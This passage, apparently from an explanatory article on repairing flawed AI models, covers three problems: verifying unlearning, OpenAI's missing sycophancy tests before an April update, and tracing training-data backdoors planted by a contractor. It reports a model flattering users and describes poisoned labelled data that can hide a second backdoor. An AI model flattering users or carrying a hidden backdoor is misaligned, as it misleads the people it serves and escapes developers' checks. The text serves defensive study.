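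Unlearning is especially hard to confirm. By definition, it succeeds if the resulting model resembles one trained without the bad examples, but the developer would have to train that second model to compare them. In practice, testers check whether the known attack still works.

A team's existing tests may also fail to cover the flaw. OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy before the April update. Results from standard evaluations and a small user trial looked good, although some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company has since added sycophancy tests. Without them, it could have released a supposedly repaired model that passed every check but flattered users as much as before.

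Testing the odd phrase cannot rule out that the contractor planted other backdoors. Shan and colleagues designed their method to trace an observed attack, so it would leave the examples for a second, unused backdoor in the dataset. The retailer's safest response is to discard everything the contractor labelled, including examples that look harmless. The retailer can do this only if it recorded who labelled each example.
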